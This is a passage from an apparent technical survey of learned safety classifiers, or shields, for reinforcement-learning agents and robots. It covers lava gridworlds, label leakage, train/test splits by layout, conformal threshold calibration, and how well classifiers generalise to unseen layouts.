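A badly designed test can give a perfect score to a classifier that would fail in a layout it wasn't trained on. The designers also have to choose the classifier's threshold and decide what the agent does, and what it learns, when the shield blocks an action.

### What goes into the classifier

Each training example consists of a description of the state, an action, and a risk label from the map. On the five-by-five grid, the description could be the agent's row and column, but the same coordinates and action can have a different risk label in a layout where the lava is elsewhere. Quantities measured relative to the agent's position carry over better to new layouts.

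The master's thesis *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026) describes each state of a ball in a simulated maze with seven numbers. Two give the direction away from the nearest wall, two give the ball's velocity, and two give its distances from the goal and the wall. The last is the approach speed, v · (−g), where v is the velocity and g is an arrow of length 1 pointing away from the wall. This speed is 0 for a ball rolling alongside the wall and positive for one heading towards it, so the classifier can distinguish the two even when they are equally close.

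Leaving the action out of the classifier's input causes a different problem, because one unsafe action makes every other action in that state look unsafe too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Phasic Safety Oriented Policy Optimization*, by Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, uses a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, with only the state as input. It avoids the problem with labels that identify the unsafe action: 0 for a safe action, 1 if the first action is unsafe, 2 if the second is, and so on.

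With labels from a map, the designers can instead give a network one output per action and train all the outputs together.

### The loss function and rare hazards

Training adjusts the classifier to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the labels. The usual choice for two classes is the cross-entropy

L = −[y log f + (1 − y) log(1 − f)]

where y is 1 for an unsafe pair and 0 for a safe one, and f is the classifier's output. For an unsafe pair, an output of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and an output of 0.01 costs 4.6, so confident misses are the most expensive errors.

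Hazards are often too rare for this to work well. A 100-by-100 grid with a single lava cell in the middle has almost 40,000 state-action pairs, of which four are unsafe. If the network trains on random batches of 256 pairs, only about one batch in 40 contains an unsafe pair. The classifier can reach a very low average loss by labeling every pair safe.

Designers can correct for this by multiplying the loss on unsafe pairs by a weight w. Chen and Nan use weights of 5 and 20. They also gathered some of their data by steering robots into obstacles on purpose, because a competent robot rarely gets close enough to an obstacle to provide unsafe examples. Designers who have a map don't need to stage collisions, even in simulation, because a program can select more of the unsafe pairs, along with safe pairs right beside a hazard, where the classifier is most likely to be wrong.

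Both corrections change the meaning of the output. If a fraction p of similar pairs is unsafe, the output that minimises the weighted loss is

f = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

When unsafe pairs are given a weight of w = 20, a true risk p of 5 per cent gives an output f of about 0.51. Sampling unsafe pairs 20 times as often has the same effect. Designers who want to weigh misses against false refusals need p, which they can recover as f / (f + w(1 − f)) if training came close to minimizing the loss.

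### Adding a graded risk

With only safe and unsafe labels, a near miss gets the same label as an action in the middle of an empty room, so Chen and Nan give their network two outputs. The first estimates the risk of a collision, including discounted future risk, as SQRL's critic does. The second estimates a graded risk that rises as the robot gets closer to an obstacle, heads towards it, or is about to spend time inside a warning band around it. The training loss is the cross-entropy for the collision output plus the squared error for the graded output.

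In the mazes, the system responds if the collision output reaches 0.4, or if it reaches 0.3 and the graded output is high. It also responds if two separately initialised copies of the network disagree by at least 0.3, which suggests that neither was trained on enough similar examples.

Chen and Nan did not test the system without its second output, the graded risk, so it isn't clear how much that output helps. The graded risk also depends partly on what the robot happened to do in the following steps. Designers with a complete map could avoid this dependence by training the second output on the safety value V instead.

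### When the answer is among the inputs

Designers sometimes give the classifier the distance to the nearest hazard after the move, which causes label leakage, meaning that an input gives away the label. On the grid without slipping, an action is unsafe exactly when this distance is 0, so the classifier only has to learn to compare one number with 0 and will score 100 per cent in every layout. But computing the distance requires the map and the rules of movement, and a program that has both can identify unsafe actions without a classifier.

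Chen and Nan's maze data contain a milder form of this leak. The distance to the wall is an input, and the label for a collision in progress is 1 whenever that distance falls below a limit. A high score for recognising such collisions would therefore mean little, although predicting a collision several steps ahead is still a real task. Chen and Nan mainly judge their system by the collisions in complete runs, so the leak doesn't inflate their results. However, their simulator supplied exact distances, which a real robot would have to measure.

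The remedy is to withhold from the classifier any information that the agent won't have in use. If a robot will have only a camera and a speedometer, the designers can use the map to compute the labels, but the classifier's inputs must come from those two sensors. A useful check is to train a separate classifier on each input. If one of them scores nearly perfectly, the designers should find out why.

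### When the same hazard is in training and test

A test can also mislead if the designers split the examples at random. On the five-by-five grid, they might train on 64 of the 80 pairs and test on the other 16. Three pairs lead into the lava at (3,2). If one of them is in the test set, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set. A classifier that receives the agent's coordinates can learn the lava's location from that training pair. It will then pass the test by memorising the location, but will make mistakes on a grid where the lava is elsewhere.

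Splitting by episode is better but may not be enough, because test episodes can repeat training layouts. An open five-by-five grid with one lava cell and one goal has only 600 arrangements. If the designers draw an arrangement at random for every episode, about 81 per cent of test episodes will repeat one from a training set of 1,000 episodes. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) splits its data by episode in a maze where a block could occupy only seven cells, so its test covers new positions and speeds of a moving ball but not new layouts.

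Designers should put every pair from a layout into the same group, and treat rotated and mirrored copies as the same layout. Chen and Nan did something similar for a simulated robot arm, drawing training and evaluation tasks from separate pools and checking that no task was in both. If the classifier will meet narrower corridors or new hazard shapes in use, some of these should appear only in the test.

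The designers need four groups of layouts: one to train the classifier, one to choose its settings, one to set the threshold, and one for the final test. Mootz and colleagues generated the episodes for the threshold and the test only after they had fixed every model and setting, so the episodes could not influence those choices.

Counting pairs can also overstate the size of the test, because ten thousand pairs from ten layouts contain only ten independent arrangements of hazards. A classifier may fail on all the hazards in one layout for the same reason, so designers should report misses and false refusals for each layout as well as overall.

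### Choosing a threshold

A threshold of 0.5 has no special meaning, especially after weighting. Chen and Nan show how much the choice of threshold can matter in a task where a robot arm had to move an object past a wall. They compared their system with Recovery RL, which switches to a learned recovery policy when the estimated risk is too high.

| Method | Tasks completed | Episodes with a collision |
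|---|---|---|
| No shield | 90% | 94% |
| Recovery RL, threshold 0.5 | 0% | 6% |
| Recovery RL, threshold 0.8 | 92% | 97% |
| Chen and Nan's system | 95% | 13% |

With a threshold of 0.5, Recovery RL prevented most collisions but also stopped the arm from doing any of its task. At 0.8, the best of the thresholds tried afterwards, the arm completed its task but collided about as often as with no shield. The threshold is only part of the cause, because Recovery RL also discards the proposed action entirely when it takes over. Each result comes from a single training run. Chen and Nan's own system needed very different thresholds in different tasks; its main threshold was 0.4 in the mazes and 0.92 for this arm.

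Dey and colleagues chose their threshold by trial and error. A threshold of 0.9 worked best for balancing a pole. In two other tasks they used 1.0, at which a shield can block only actions that the classifier rates as certain to be unsafe.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration replaces trial and error with a calculation. The designers choose a permitted miss rate δ, and then proceed as follows:

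1. Train the classifier and stop changing it.
2. Collect n unsafe state-action pairs that played no part in the training.
3. Run the classifier on each of them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Multiply δ by n + 1, round down to a whole number k, and use the k-th smallest score as the threshold. The shield refuses any action that scores at least this much.

Mootz and colleagues had 598 held-out hazards, one from each episode, and allowed a miss rate of 0.02. Since 0.02 × 599 = 11.98, which is rounded down to 11, the threshold is the 11th smallest score. The shield would miss the ten hazards that score lower.

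The method works because a new hazard of the same kind, when ranked with the other 598, is equally likely to take any of the 599 places. The shield misses the new hazard only if the hazard scores below the threshold, which puts it among the lowest 11. The probability of a miss is therefore at most 11/599, or 1.84 per cent.

This reasoning holds even for a poor classifier. One that returned random numbers would also miss at most 2 per cent of hazards, but only by refusing about 98 per cent of all actions. A better classifier refuses fewer safe actions at the same miss rate. The best of the three image-based classifiers that Mootz and colleagues compared refused 4 per cent of safe actions when allowed to miss 20 per cent of hazards, 16 per cent when allowed to miss 2 per cent, and 28 per cent when allowed to miss 0.2 per cent.

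Because k must be at least 1, the designers need at least 1/δ − 1 hazards, which is 49 for a miss rate of 0.02 and 9,999 for 0.0001. Collecting 9,999 real accidents would be impractical, but a program with a map and a layout generator can produce that many unsafe pairs in minutes. The pairs should come from different layouts, because hazards from the same layout are not independent.

Using only the minimum of 49 hazards is risky because the 2 per cent miss rate is an average over all the sets of hazards that the designers might have drawn, and any single set can give a higher rate. With 49 hazards, the lowest score alone determines the threshold, and the true miss rate has about an 8 per cent chance of being above 5 per cent. With 598 hazards, that chance is negligible, although the rate still has roughly a one-in-three chance of being slightly above 2 per cent.

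The rate is also an average over all kinds of hazard, so a classifier can stay within it while missing many hazards of a rare kind, as long as it catches nearly all of the common ones. If one kind matters more, the designers can calibrate on that kind separately.

### How a learning agent breaks the guarantee

Conformal calibration assumes that future hazards are exchangeable with the calibration hazards, meaning that shuffling them together would not change how likely any sequence of scores is. If the calibration hazards come from wide corridors and the agent moves to narrow ones, the new scores may all be lower, and the ranking argument fails.

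A learning agent can violate the assumption even if it stays in the same building. For example, an agent might at first propose 50 different unsafe actions per episode, of which the shield refuses 49. If the agent learns to stop proposing actions that the shield refuses, only one unsafe proposal remains, and the classifier misses it every time. The miss rate among unsafe proposals has then risen from 2 to 100 per cent, although the classifier and the threshold haven't changed. The agent is no more dangerous than before, unless the missed action brings a reward and the agent starts to seek it out.

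*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) calls this feedback covariate shift. Past data shape the agent's policy, which determines what data come next, so the usual guarantees don't directly apply. Mootz and colleagues calibrate for random actions and leave planner-proposed actions to future work.

Several papers propose ways to restore the guarantee. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reweights the calibration examples to match the agent's changed behaviour. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds an offset for the difference between one policy and the next, because a threshold from the old policy's data isn't directly valid for the new one. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses adaptive calibration, which limits the long-run error rate instead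 of the probability of each error, so many errors can still occur close together.

In *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents*, Katz, Braimah and colleagues (2026) deliberately violated exchangeability in experiments, and the rate of failures their method did not prevent rose fairly gently. These experiments do not establish an upper bound on that rate when exchangeability is violated.

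If the designers have a map of the training environment, they can fix this more directly. They can stop the agent's learning, run the agent in a simulator, label its proposals from the map, and recalibrate the threshold on the unsafe ones. Even if the agent doesn't change after that, the new threshold may not suit it perfectly, because a different threshold leads the agent into different states. The designers may therefore have to repeat the process.

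### Why a 2 per cent miss rate may be too high

The permitted miss rate applies to a single unsafe proposal, but an agent may make many of them in an episode. If it makes m proposals and the misses are independent, the probability of at least one miss is

1 − (1 − δ)ᵐ

If a shield misses 2 per cent of unsafe actions (δ = 0.02) and the agent proposes 50 of them in an episode, the probability that the shield lets at least one through is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent.

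To keep the probability of a miss over the whole episode to 1 per cent, the designers would need a miss rate of about 0.0002 per proposal, which requires at least 4,999 calibration hazards. They would also have to accept more false refusals, which had already reached 28 per cent in the maze at a miss rate of 0.002.

In practice, misses are rarely independent. If an agent tries to move towards the same lava cell 50 times from the same spot, the classifier will give the same result each time, so the risk per episode is closer to 2 per cent than to 64. Misses are closer to independent when the 50 proposals are made in different places. The risk depends on the agent as well as the classifier, so designers can also reduce it by teaching the agent to make fewer unsafe proposals.

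### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

There are two main ways to connect a shield to an agent. In pre-shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. In post-shielding, the agent can propose any action, and the shield replaces unsafe ones.

Pre-shielding leaves the choice among the allowed actions to the agent, which has more information about the task. It suits agents with a few distinct actions because the classifier has to evaluate every action at every step. This takes little computation with four moves but is impossible with a steering angle that can take any value. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, several common learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. Pranger and Könighofer's software connects its shields in this way.

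Post-shielding works with almost any agent, but replacing the agent's actions can slow down its exploration. A shield can reduce this slowdown by choosing an action similar to the one the agent proposed or, if the agent ranks its actions, the next-best one.

Chen and Nan's system intervenes only when the robot is moving towards an obstacle. At moderate risk, it makes a small correction to the proposed action by sampling nearby actions (64 in the mazes), keeping those with a lower estimated collision risk, and refining the best few. When the robot is very close to an obstacle and the risk is high, a recovery policy takes over. In the larger maze, collisions occurred in 63 per cent of episodes without the system, 46 per cent with only the small corrections, 51 per cent with only the recovery policy, and 40 per cent with both. Success at the task hardly changed.

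These corrections were applied to a trained policy that was no longer learning. The search also favours actions with low estimated risk, and some of those will be unsafe actions whose risk the classifier has underestimated.

### What the agent learns from a refusal

If the agent is still learning, the designers have to decide which action each update applies to. Suppose every step on the five-by-five grid earns a reward of −1, so the agent looks for the shortest route. From (1,1), the goal is four moves away, and the best action is worth −4. The agent proposes to move right, into the lava, but the shield makes it move left instead, to a cell five moves from the goal.

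If the program records this step under "right", the agent will learn that moving right is worth −6 and leads safely to the cell on its left, so it will treat the lava as harmless. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends tying the reward to the action the shield chose.

This corrects the record for "left", but the agent still learns nothing about "right". If all estimates start at 0, the estimate for "right" stays at 0 while the estimates for the other moves fall below it. The agent will then propose moving right into the lava every time it visits (1,1), and the classifier could miss the hazard on any of those visits.

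Penalizing the agent for refused proposals solves this. With a penalty of −10 and the step size of 0.5 from the earlier Q-learning example, one refusal lowers the estimate for "right" to −5. This is below the best move's −4, and the agent has not touched the lava.

Dey and colleagues keep the penalties separate from the main policy at first, to avoid making the agent too timid. In their example, the shortest route to a treasure takes four moves past a volcanic crater, and repeated falls might teach an agent to take an eight-move detour instead. They store each refused proposal with a penalty, then train a second policy on these records and the agent's ordinary experience. The main policy imitates the second one in the states where refusals or failures occurred, and keeps its own behaviour elsewhere.

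In four simulated balancing and landing tasks, the method had 12 to 55 per cent fewer failures during training than the same learning algorithm with only a penalty for failures. Many episodes still failed, including 715 of 1,408 in one balancing task, because the shield began with no knowledge and had to learn from accidents. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the second policy from that of the shield.

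Penalties make false refusals more harmful. If the classifier wrongly refuses the move into the gap at (2,2), the agent learns that the only route to the goal is bad. It may keep avoiding the gap even after the designers correct the classifier.

Refusals can also distort a classifier that keeps learning from experience. Chen and Nan point out that a successful intervention leaves a record of a high-risk state with no collision, which can teach the classifier that the state was safe. They reduce this problem by mixing older data, including collisions, into every batch. Labels from a map don't have this problem because they don't depend on what happened next.

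Changing the shield during training also has a drawback. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an algorithm that is guaranteed to converge without a shield also converges with one, as long as the shield stays fixed. In some environments in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent's reward dropped when the shield changed and recovered only as the agent adapted. It is therefore better to update a classifier or its threshold occasionally than after every episode.

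### When the shield refuses every action

A shield may block every action because the agent is in an unrecoverable state, where no action will help, or because the classifier overestimates the danger. For example, braking is safe at (6,3) on the track, but a classifier might score braking at 0.6 and the other two actions at 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, the shield would block all three.

The shield therefore needs a rule for such cases. It can allow only the action with the lowest estimated risk, which at (6,3) is braking, or it can use a fixed backup policy, such as braking or landing. The designers can also relax the safety requirement.

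Each time Dey and colleagues' shield refuses an action, the agent proposes another. After a set number of refusals, the shield carries out the first proposal. This keeps training going, but choosing the proposal with the lowest score would be just as easy and probably safer. Chen and Nan's system also carries out the original action if its search finds nothing sufficiently better and the recovery policy has not taken over.

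Testing the backup policy also makes it safe to refuse an action. Mootz and colleagues label an action unsafe if the ball touches something during the action or while braking afterwards. As in model predictive shielding, refusing an action then cannot cause an accident unless the classifier has already missed an unsafe one, and the calibrated threshold limits how often that happens.

### Removing the shield

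An agent can perform perfectly behind a shield without having learned to be safe. Pre-shielding makes this easy to overlook, because the agent never tries a forbidden action. On the grid with a reward of −1 per step, the estimate for moving right from (1,1) stays at 0 throughout training, while the estimates for the permitted moves fall below 0. If the designers then remove the shield, the agent moves right into the lava because that move has the highest estimate.

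*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) reports a similar dependence in simulated drone flights through mazes. A safety layer corrected the drone's acceleration during training and flight. About two thirds of the accelerations the trained policy proposed broke the safety constraint, but every acceleration the layer applied satisfied it.

Phasing the shield out gradually can help, as it did for Carr and colleagues' agents. Penalizing the agent for refused proposals should also help, but Dey and colleagues did not test their agent with the shield off. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) train the policy to avoid dangerous regions and also keep a shield on, so neither has to be perfect.

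Before removing a shield, the designers can run the trained agent behind it and use the map to count the unsafe actions the agent proposes. This causes no accidents, and the count measures both how much the agent depends on the shield and how many unsafe actions the classifier would have to catch. The count applies only to the layouts tested, so some of them should be new to both the agent and the classifier.

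## Does the classifier work in layouts it was not trained on?

Suppose the designers train a classifier on the five-by-five grid and then move the gap in the lava from row 2 to row 1. There is now lava at (2,2), and the agent has to cross at (1,2). A classifier that memorised coordinates accepts moving right from (2,1), which now leads into the lava, and refuses moving right from (1,1), which now leads into the gap. It makes the same two mistakes on the other side of the lava.

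The classifier still correctly labels 72 (95 per cent) of the 76 state-action pairs that exist in both grids. But of the five moves from column 1 to column 2, it permits only the one from (2,1), which is fatal. An agent that learned to walk straight along row 2 will make that move.

DeepMind (2017) describes a similar test for agents. In training, the shortest path to the goal passes beside a lake of lava. In the test, the lake shifts into the next row and blocks that path, so the agent must take a slightly longer path that it never needed in training.

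Training on more layouts does not help a classifier whose only inputs are the agent's coordinates and the action. If the gap is equally likely to be in any of the five rows, moving right from column 1 is unsafe in four out of five layouts, whatever the row. The classifier can do no better than output 0.8 for all five moves. The shield then refuses every crossing if its threshold is below 0.8, and accepts every crossing, including the fatal ones, if its threshold is higher.

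### A view of the surroundings

A classifier can work in new layouts if its inputs describe what is around the agent. On the grid where the agent doesn't slip, the immediate risk of a move depends only on what is in the cell it leads to. A classifier that receives the contents of the four neighbouring cells needs to learn four rules, one for each direction, and they hold wherever the lava is.

A picture of the whole grid contains the same information as the local view, but it is harder for a simple network to use. If the picture is fed in as one long list of pixel values, lava to the right of (1,1) and lava to the right of (3,3) appear in different parts of the list, and nothing in the network's design makes it treat them alike. An open five-by-five grid has 80 combinations of an agent position and a neighbouring lava cell, compared with four in the local view.

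Relative inputs also make a test in new layouts easier to pass than it seems. *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning* (2025) makes this point about Safety Gymnasium, a popular set of simulated tasks in which the agent senses its surroundings much as a laser scanner would. An agent there can reach a goal anywhere once it has learned to reduce its distance from the goal to zero. The same reasoning applies to hazards, so success in a new location doesn't show that the agent can handle unfamiliar observations. Some problems, such as changing one type of living cell into another, may not allow relative inputs at all.

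If the agent has momentum, the classifier's view must also cover the agent's stopping distance. On the track, an action that brings the agent to speed 3 means it will travel at least 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells before it can stop. A classifier that sees only five cells ahead therefore can't always tell whether the action is safe. At a top speed of 10, it would have to see 55 cells ahead.

The network in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) has a view of this sort. It receives the positions of the track's left and right edges relative to the vehicle, at one-metre intervals for the next 254 metres. The vehicle covers this distance in five seconds at its maximum speed, which is therefore about 180 km/h. It would need about 160 metres to stop from that speed if it braked at 8 m/s², like the car in the earlier example, so the view is long enough.

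Designers can also write safety rules about kinds of object. *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) uses hand-written rules that penalise an agent for touching anything labelled "lava", wherever it is. The rules can depend on past events. In a grid inspired by the game Minecraft, one version permits the agent to deal with lava once it has collected wood and visited a workbench, since it could then build a bridge. Such rules need no retraining when the lava moves, but they rely on the agent to recognise lava, which it may not always do.

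### Lava grids with up to 1,000 training layouts

Kenton and colleagues tested whether a learned classifier could prevent accidents in new layouts of their five-by-five lava grids. They trained agents on between 1 and 1,000 layouts, then ran them in other layouts without further learning. The agent saw the whole grid in the Full setting, but in the Reveal setting it saw only the three-by-three block around it and whatever it had already uncovered.

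After the agent had trained, a separate classifier network learned from the agent's recorded moves to predict the probability of a catastrophe. In the test, if the predicted probability for the agent's preferred action was above 0.5, the agent had to try its next-best action. If every action was above 0.5, the episode ended.

Kenton and colleagues also tried an ensemble of nine agents, each trained separately from different random starting values. They averaged the agents' estimates of each action's value to reduce the influence of any one agent's mistake. In one test layout, one agent acting alone would have moved left into the lava, but either the average or the classifier would have prevented this.

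The standard agent did not reliably avoid the lava in new layouts, even after training on 1,000 layouts and performing almost perfectly on those. The classifier and the ensemble reduced the number of catastrophes, even with very few training layouts, but did not eliminate them. In the workshop version's plots for the Reveal setting, the axis for solved layouts is marked from 25 to 75 per cent and the axis for catastrophes from 0 to 9 per cent. Even the worst agents therefore ended up in the lava in at most about one test layout in ten, which is still far too often for a hazard that the agent must never enter.

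Many of the test layouts may also have closely matched training layouts, because Kenton and colleagues count a different starting position for the agent as a different environment. A thousand random training environments would cover most of the 600 arrangements of lava and goal on an open grid, so many test environments could differ from a training environment only in the agent's starting cell. If so, the remaining accidents are more worrying, because the agents failed in arrangements they had already trained on.

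Seeing the whole grid helped the agents solve more test layouts but made little difference to how often they entered the lava. This makes sense if danger depends only on the neighbouring cells, which the agents can see in both settings.

### Why the classifier was too cautious

When there were more than 100 training layouts, the agent with the classifier solved fewer test layouts than the agent without it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the classifier produced too many false refusals, which ended some episodes before the agent could reach the goal. In its own post about the work, the Oxford research group OATML (2019) states that the modifications did not reduce the percentage of layouts solved, but the paper reports this exception for the classifier.

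A single false refusal may prevent an agent from finishing. Suppose the classifier wrongly refuses the move from (2,1) into the gap, so the agent takes its next-best action and steps back to (2,0). Its best move from there is right again, to (2,1), where the classifier refuses the same move again. Because neither the agent nor the classifier is still learning, the agent can go back and forth until its fifty steps run out. Kenton and colleagues did not test whether this happened, but they treated running out of time as an acceptable failure, unlike entering the lava.

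A map would make it easier to train a better classifier because it would provide labels for all 55,200 state-action pairs in the 600 open arrangements. Kenton and colleagues labelled only the moves their agent made, which became less varied as it learned.

Kenton and colleagues deliberately limited the number of layouts in the experiment because realistic simulations can be expensive to build. They cite a 2018 finding by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues that agents could generalise perfectly on similar grids after training on 10,000 of them. That work did not measure safety, and small grids cost much less to build than realistic simulations.

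### Jumps that end in lava

Kenton and colleagues also studied CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through levels to reach a coin. They trained ensembles of five agents and found that averaging them did not significantly reduce catastrophes in new levels. According to OATML, a jump can take about five steps to land in lava, and the agent can't change where it lands once it is in the air.

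The researchers suspect that averaging made the results worse by mixing incompatible plans. For example, one agent might jump early and another late, and an average that favours the first agent at one step and the second at the next may produce neither jump. This did not matter on the lava grids, because each move took effect immediately.

They then tested whether the ensemble could at least predict accidents, so that a person could step in. The warning score combined the average of the agents' estimates of future reward with how much those estimates varied. In 1,000 test levels, accidents were much easier to predict one step ahead than ten. Including the variation between agents improved one-step predictions after training on only 10 levels, but it helped less for predictions further ahead or after training on 200 levels.

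Predicting a fatal landing one step ahead is easier but of little use here. If the jump takes five steps to land, a person warned one step before landing can no longer correct it. To be useful, the warning has to come before take-off. A program with the level's map could label that moment by working out where each jump lands, but the classifier would still need a view that includes the landing place.

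### A moving obstacle in larger grids

Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta obtained better results with a moving obstacle in *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*. The classifier from their 10-by-10 grid detects states from which a collision is possible within two steps. They used it in three random 15-by-15 grids, each with five blocked cells, while new agents learned to reach the goal. When the classifier detected such a state, a safe policy took over from the agent.

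With training data from a Q-learning agent, the classifier's accuracy of 0.92 came with an F1 score of 0.83. The F1 score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where R is the share of dangerous states that the classifier recognises and P is the share of its alarms that are correct. These two scores do not determine the miss rate. If all the errors were false alarms, the miss rate would be 0, and if they were all misses, it would be about 29 per cent.

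The table shows the average number of training episodes that ended in a collision in the new grids, over 20 runs of 2,000 episodes each. SARSA is similar to Q-learning, but its value estimates take the agent's own random actions into account.

| Grid | Q-learning alone | Q-learning with the classifier | SARSA alone | SARSA with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.7% | 6.2% | 17.0% | 1.1% |
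| 2 | 14.8% | 3.2% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 12.9% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 2.7% |

With the classifier, the Q-learning agent had about 124 collisions per run in the first grid, compared with 574 without it. The agent also reached the goal more often, in 86 per cent of episodes compared with 68 per cent.

However, the classifier still received only the distance to the obstacle and the two directions, not the grid's larger size or its blocked cells. An obstacle two cells away and moving up therefore gives the same inputs in a 15-by-15 grid as in a 10-by-10 one. This is a good way to design a classifier, but it means the experiment did not test whether a classifier can find the hazard in a new layout.

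The inputs may also explain some of the errors, because distance alone does not show which side of the agent the obstacle is on. An obstacle two cells above the agent and moving up, away from it, can look the same as one two cells below and moving up, towards it. Designers who have a map could instead supply the obstacle's row and column relative to the agent.

A program made the labels by searching the agent's exploratory episodes and marking the states that came up to two steps before a collision, so they were not a full calculation from the map. Exploring agents have three actions (turn left, turn right and move forward), which makes nine possible sequences of two actions. If only one of the nine leads to a collision, most random visits to that state will end without one, and a rarely visited state may never get the right label. A program given the rules of movement could check all nine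 sequences.

Entezami and colleagues also wrote the safe policy by hand for this particular obstacle, which moves only up and down. The agent waits if the obstacle is approaching. If the agent is in the obstacle's path, it takes the shortest way out and then waits. The classifier and this policy together reduced collisions, and a simple rule such as "use the safe policy within two cells of the obstacle" might have worked nearly as well in place of the classifier. Entezami and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable safe policy can be hard to define elsewhere, and that their classifier makes mistakes, so it is unsuitable as the only protection in sensitive fields such as medicine.

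### Harder tests on roads

Some recent experiments use layouts that differ more from the training ones. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, trains agents on grids with the obstacles and goals towards the centre, then tests them on grids with a different structure. These agents adapt their behaviour and have no separate classifier, but designers could use the same kind of split to test one.

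*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a safety layer on simulated roads. The main benchmark is a road where traffic merges, and the new layouts are a highway, an intersection and a racetrack. Average collision rates fell in all three new layouts, by different amounts in each. The paper presents this as a stress test and does not claim that the method works everywhere.

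Three layouts are too few to show that the classifier generally works in layouts it was not trained on. A safety system that fails in 63 per cent of layouts has a 5 per cent chance of working in all three chosen at random. The three grids used by Entezami and colleagues are also too few, however many episodes the agents completed in each.

*Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports mixed results. Its method uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to help a driving agent anticipate danger. On new maps of medium difficulty, 26 per cent of episodes ended in catastrophe with this method, compared with 41 per cent with the standard one. The advantage was probably real, although the 100 episodes for each method covered only 20 different maps. Merging traffic on these maps gave the agent several steps of warning. On easy maps, the method did slightly worse than the standard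 one, with catastrophe in 35 per cent of episodes compared with 30 per cent.

In a simulated racing task, the car trained with the standard method hardly moved on new maps, and its average reward fell from about 40 in training to about 0.1. Its lower catastrophe rate, 2 per cent of episodes compared with 8 per cent for the new method, therefore does not show that it was safer. Catastrophe rates in new layouts mean little unless researchers also report how much of the task the agent completed.

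### Learning from computed safety values

The most promising evidence comes from networks that learn the safety value V, the smallest margin the agent will have if it acts as well as possible. Researchers compute V offline from known obstacles and rules of movement, then train the network to predict it from what a robot can sense. This is like training a classifier from a map, except that the network predicts a number instead of a safe or unsafe label.

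Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024), in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, used this approach to protect a four-legged robot in places it had no map of. Their network receives a laser scan of the surroundings and an estimate of how far the robot's recent movements have departed from the model, for instance because the robot slipped. The network becomes more cautious when these departures are larger. When the predicted value falls too low, a shield replaces the robot's command with the closest safe one.

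Lin and colleagues report that the shield kept a real robot safe in narrow corridors, on rough ground, around moving obstacles, and even when a person tried to steer it into a collision. The same network worked with several different controllers because V assumes the best possible policy. These tests, which go well beyond a five-by-five grid, show that labels from known hazards can be useful in unmapped places, but a set of successful demonstrations doesn't establish how rarely the network fails.

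*ORN-CBF* (2025) rules out one type of failure by giving the network less to learn. V can never be greater than the present margin g, so one can write it as

V = g − c

where c is a correction that is zero or more. A program calculates g directly from the obstacles the robot has observed, and the network learns only c. Since c cannot be negative, V is never greater than g, so the network can't label a state inside an observed obstacle as safe, however bad its predictions are.

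The track shows why the correction can carry over to new layouts. At (4,2), the margin is 5 and V is 4, so the correction is 1. At (7,3), the margin is 2 and V is −1, so the correction is 3. These corrections equal the number of cells the agent covers while braking from speeds 2 and 3. Wherever the agent can still stop, the correction depends only on its speed, so moving the end of the track doesn't change it. In a building with corners and several obstacles, the correction also depends on the robot's surroundings, so the network has to predict it from the current observation.

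*ORN-CBF* reports that its method performs robustly in environments unlike those it was trained on. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, a dissertation that includes the method, extends it to moving obstacles. In its simulations and experiments with ground and flying robots, the learned values prevented collisions better than methods based on distance or hand-written formulas.

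*ORN-CBF* computes its training labels with a numerical method that has the usual limit of about six state variables. To get past this limit, the dissertation develops a search that tries only combinations of the most extreme control inputs, such as full braking or a full turn, and uses the results to train networks for systems with up to 13 variables. The search only approximates V, so the labels may contain errors.

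The network can still miss an unrecoverable state. If it predicted a correction of 1 at (7,3) instead of 3, V would be +1, and the shield would let the agent accelerate into a state from which it could no longer stop.

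## Can a classifier recognise hazards from camera images alone?

Lin and colleagues used laser scans, which measure the distance to each obstacle directly. A network given only colour camera images has to work out what is an obstacle, how far away it is and which way it is moving. Designers can still use known hazard locations to train a classifier for a robot that relies on a camera, as long as their simulator can also render the camera's images.

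### Privileged labels

In robotics, privileged information is information that is available during training but not when the robot is in use. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives contact forces, exact speeds and the shape of the terrain as examples. A privileged label is a risk label computed from such information. For each training example, the simulator supplies an image and the exact position of everything in it. A program computes the label from the positions, but the classifier receives only the image and the proposed action, so the robot can use it without knowing the positions.

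*CAD2RL* (Sadeghi and Levine, 2016) used privileged labels to teach a small drone to fly indoors with one camera. It divided each image into a 41-by-41 grid, with each square representing a direction the drone could fly. The simulator first drew a one-metre line in each direction and labelled the direction unsafe if the line hit something.

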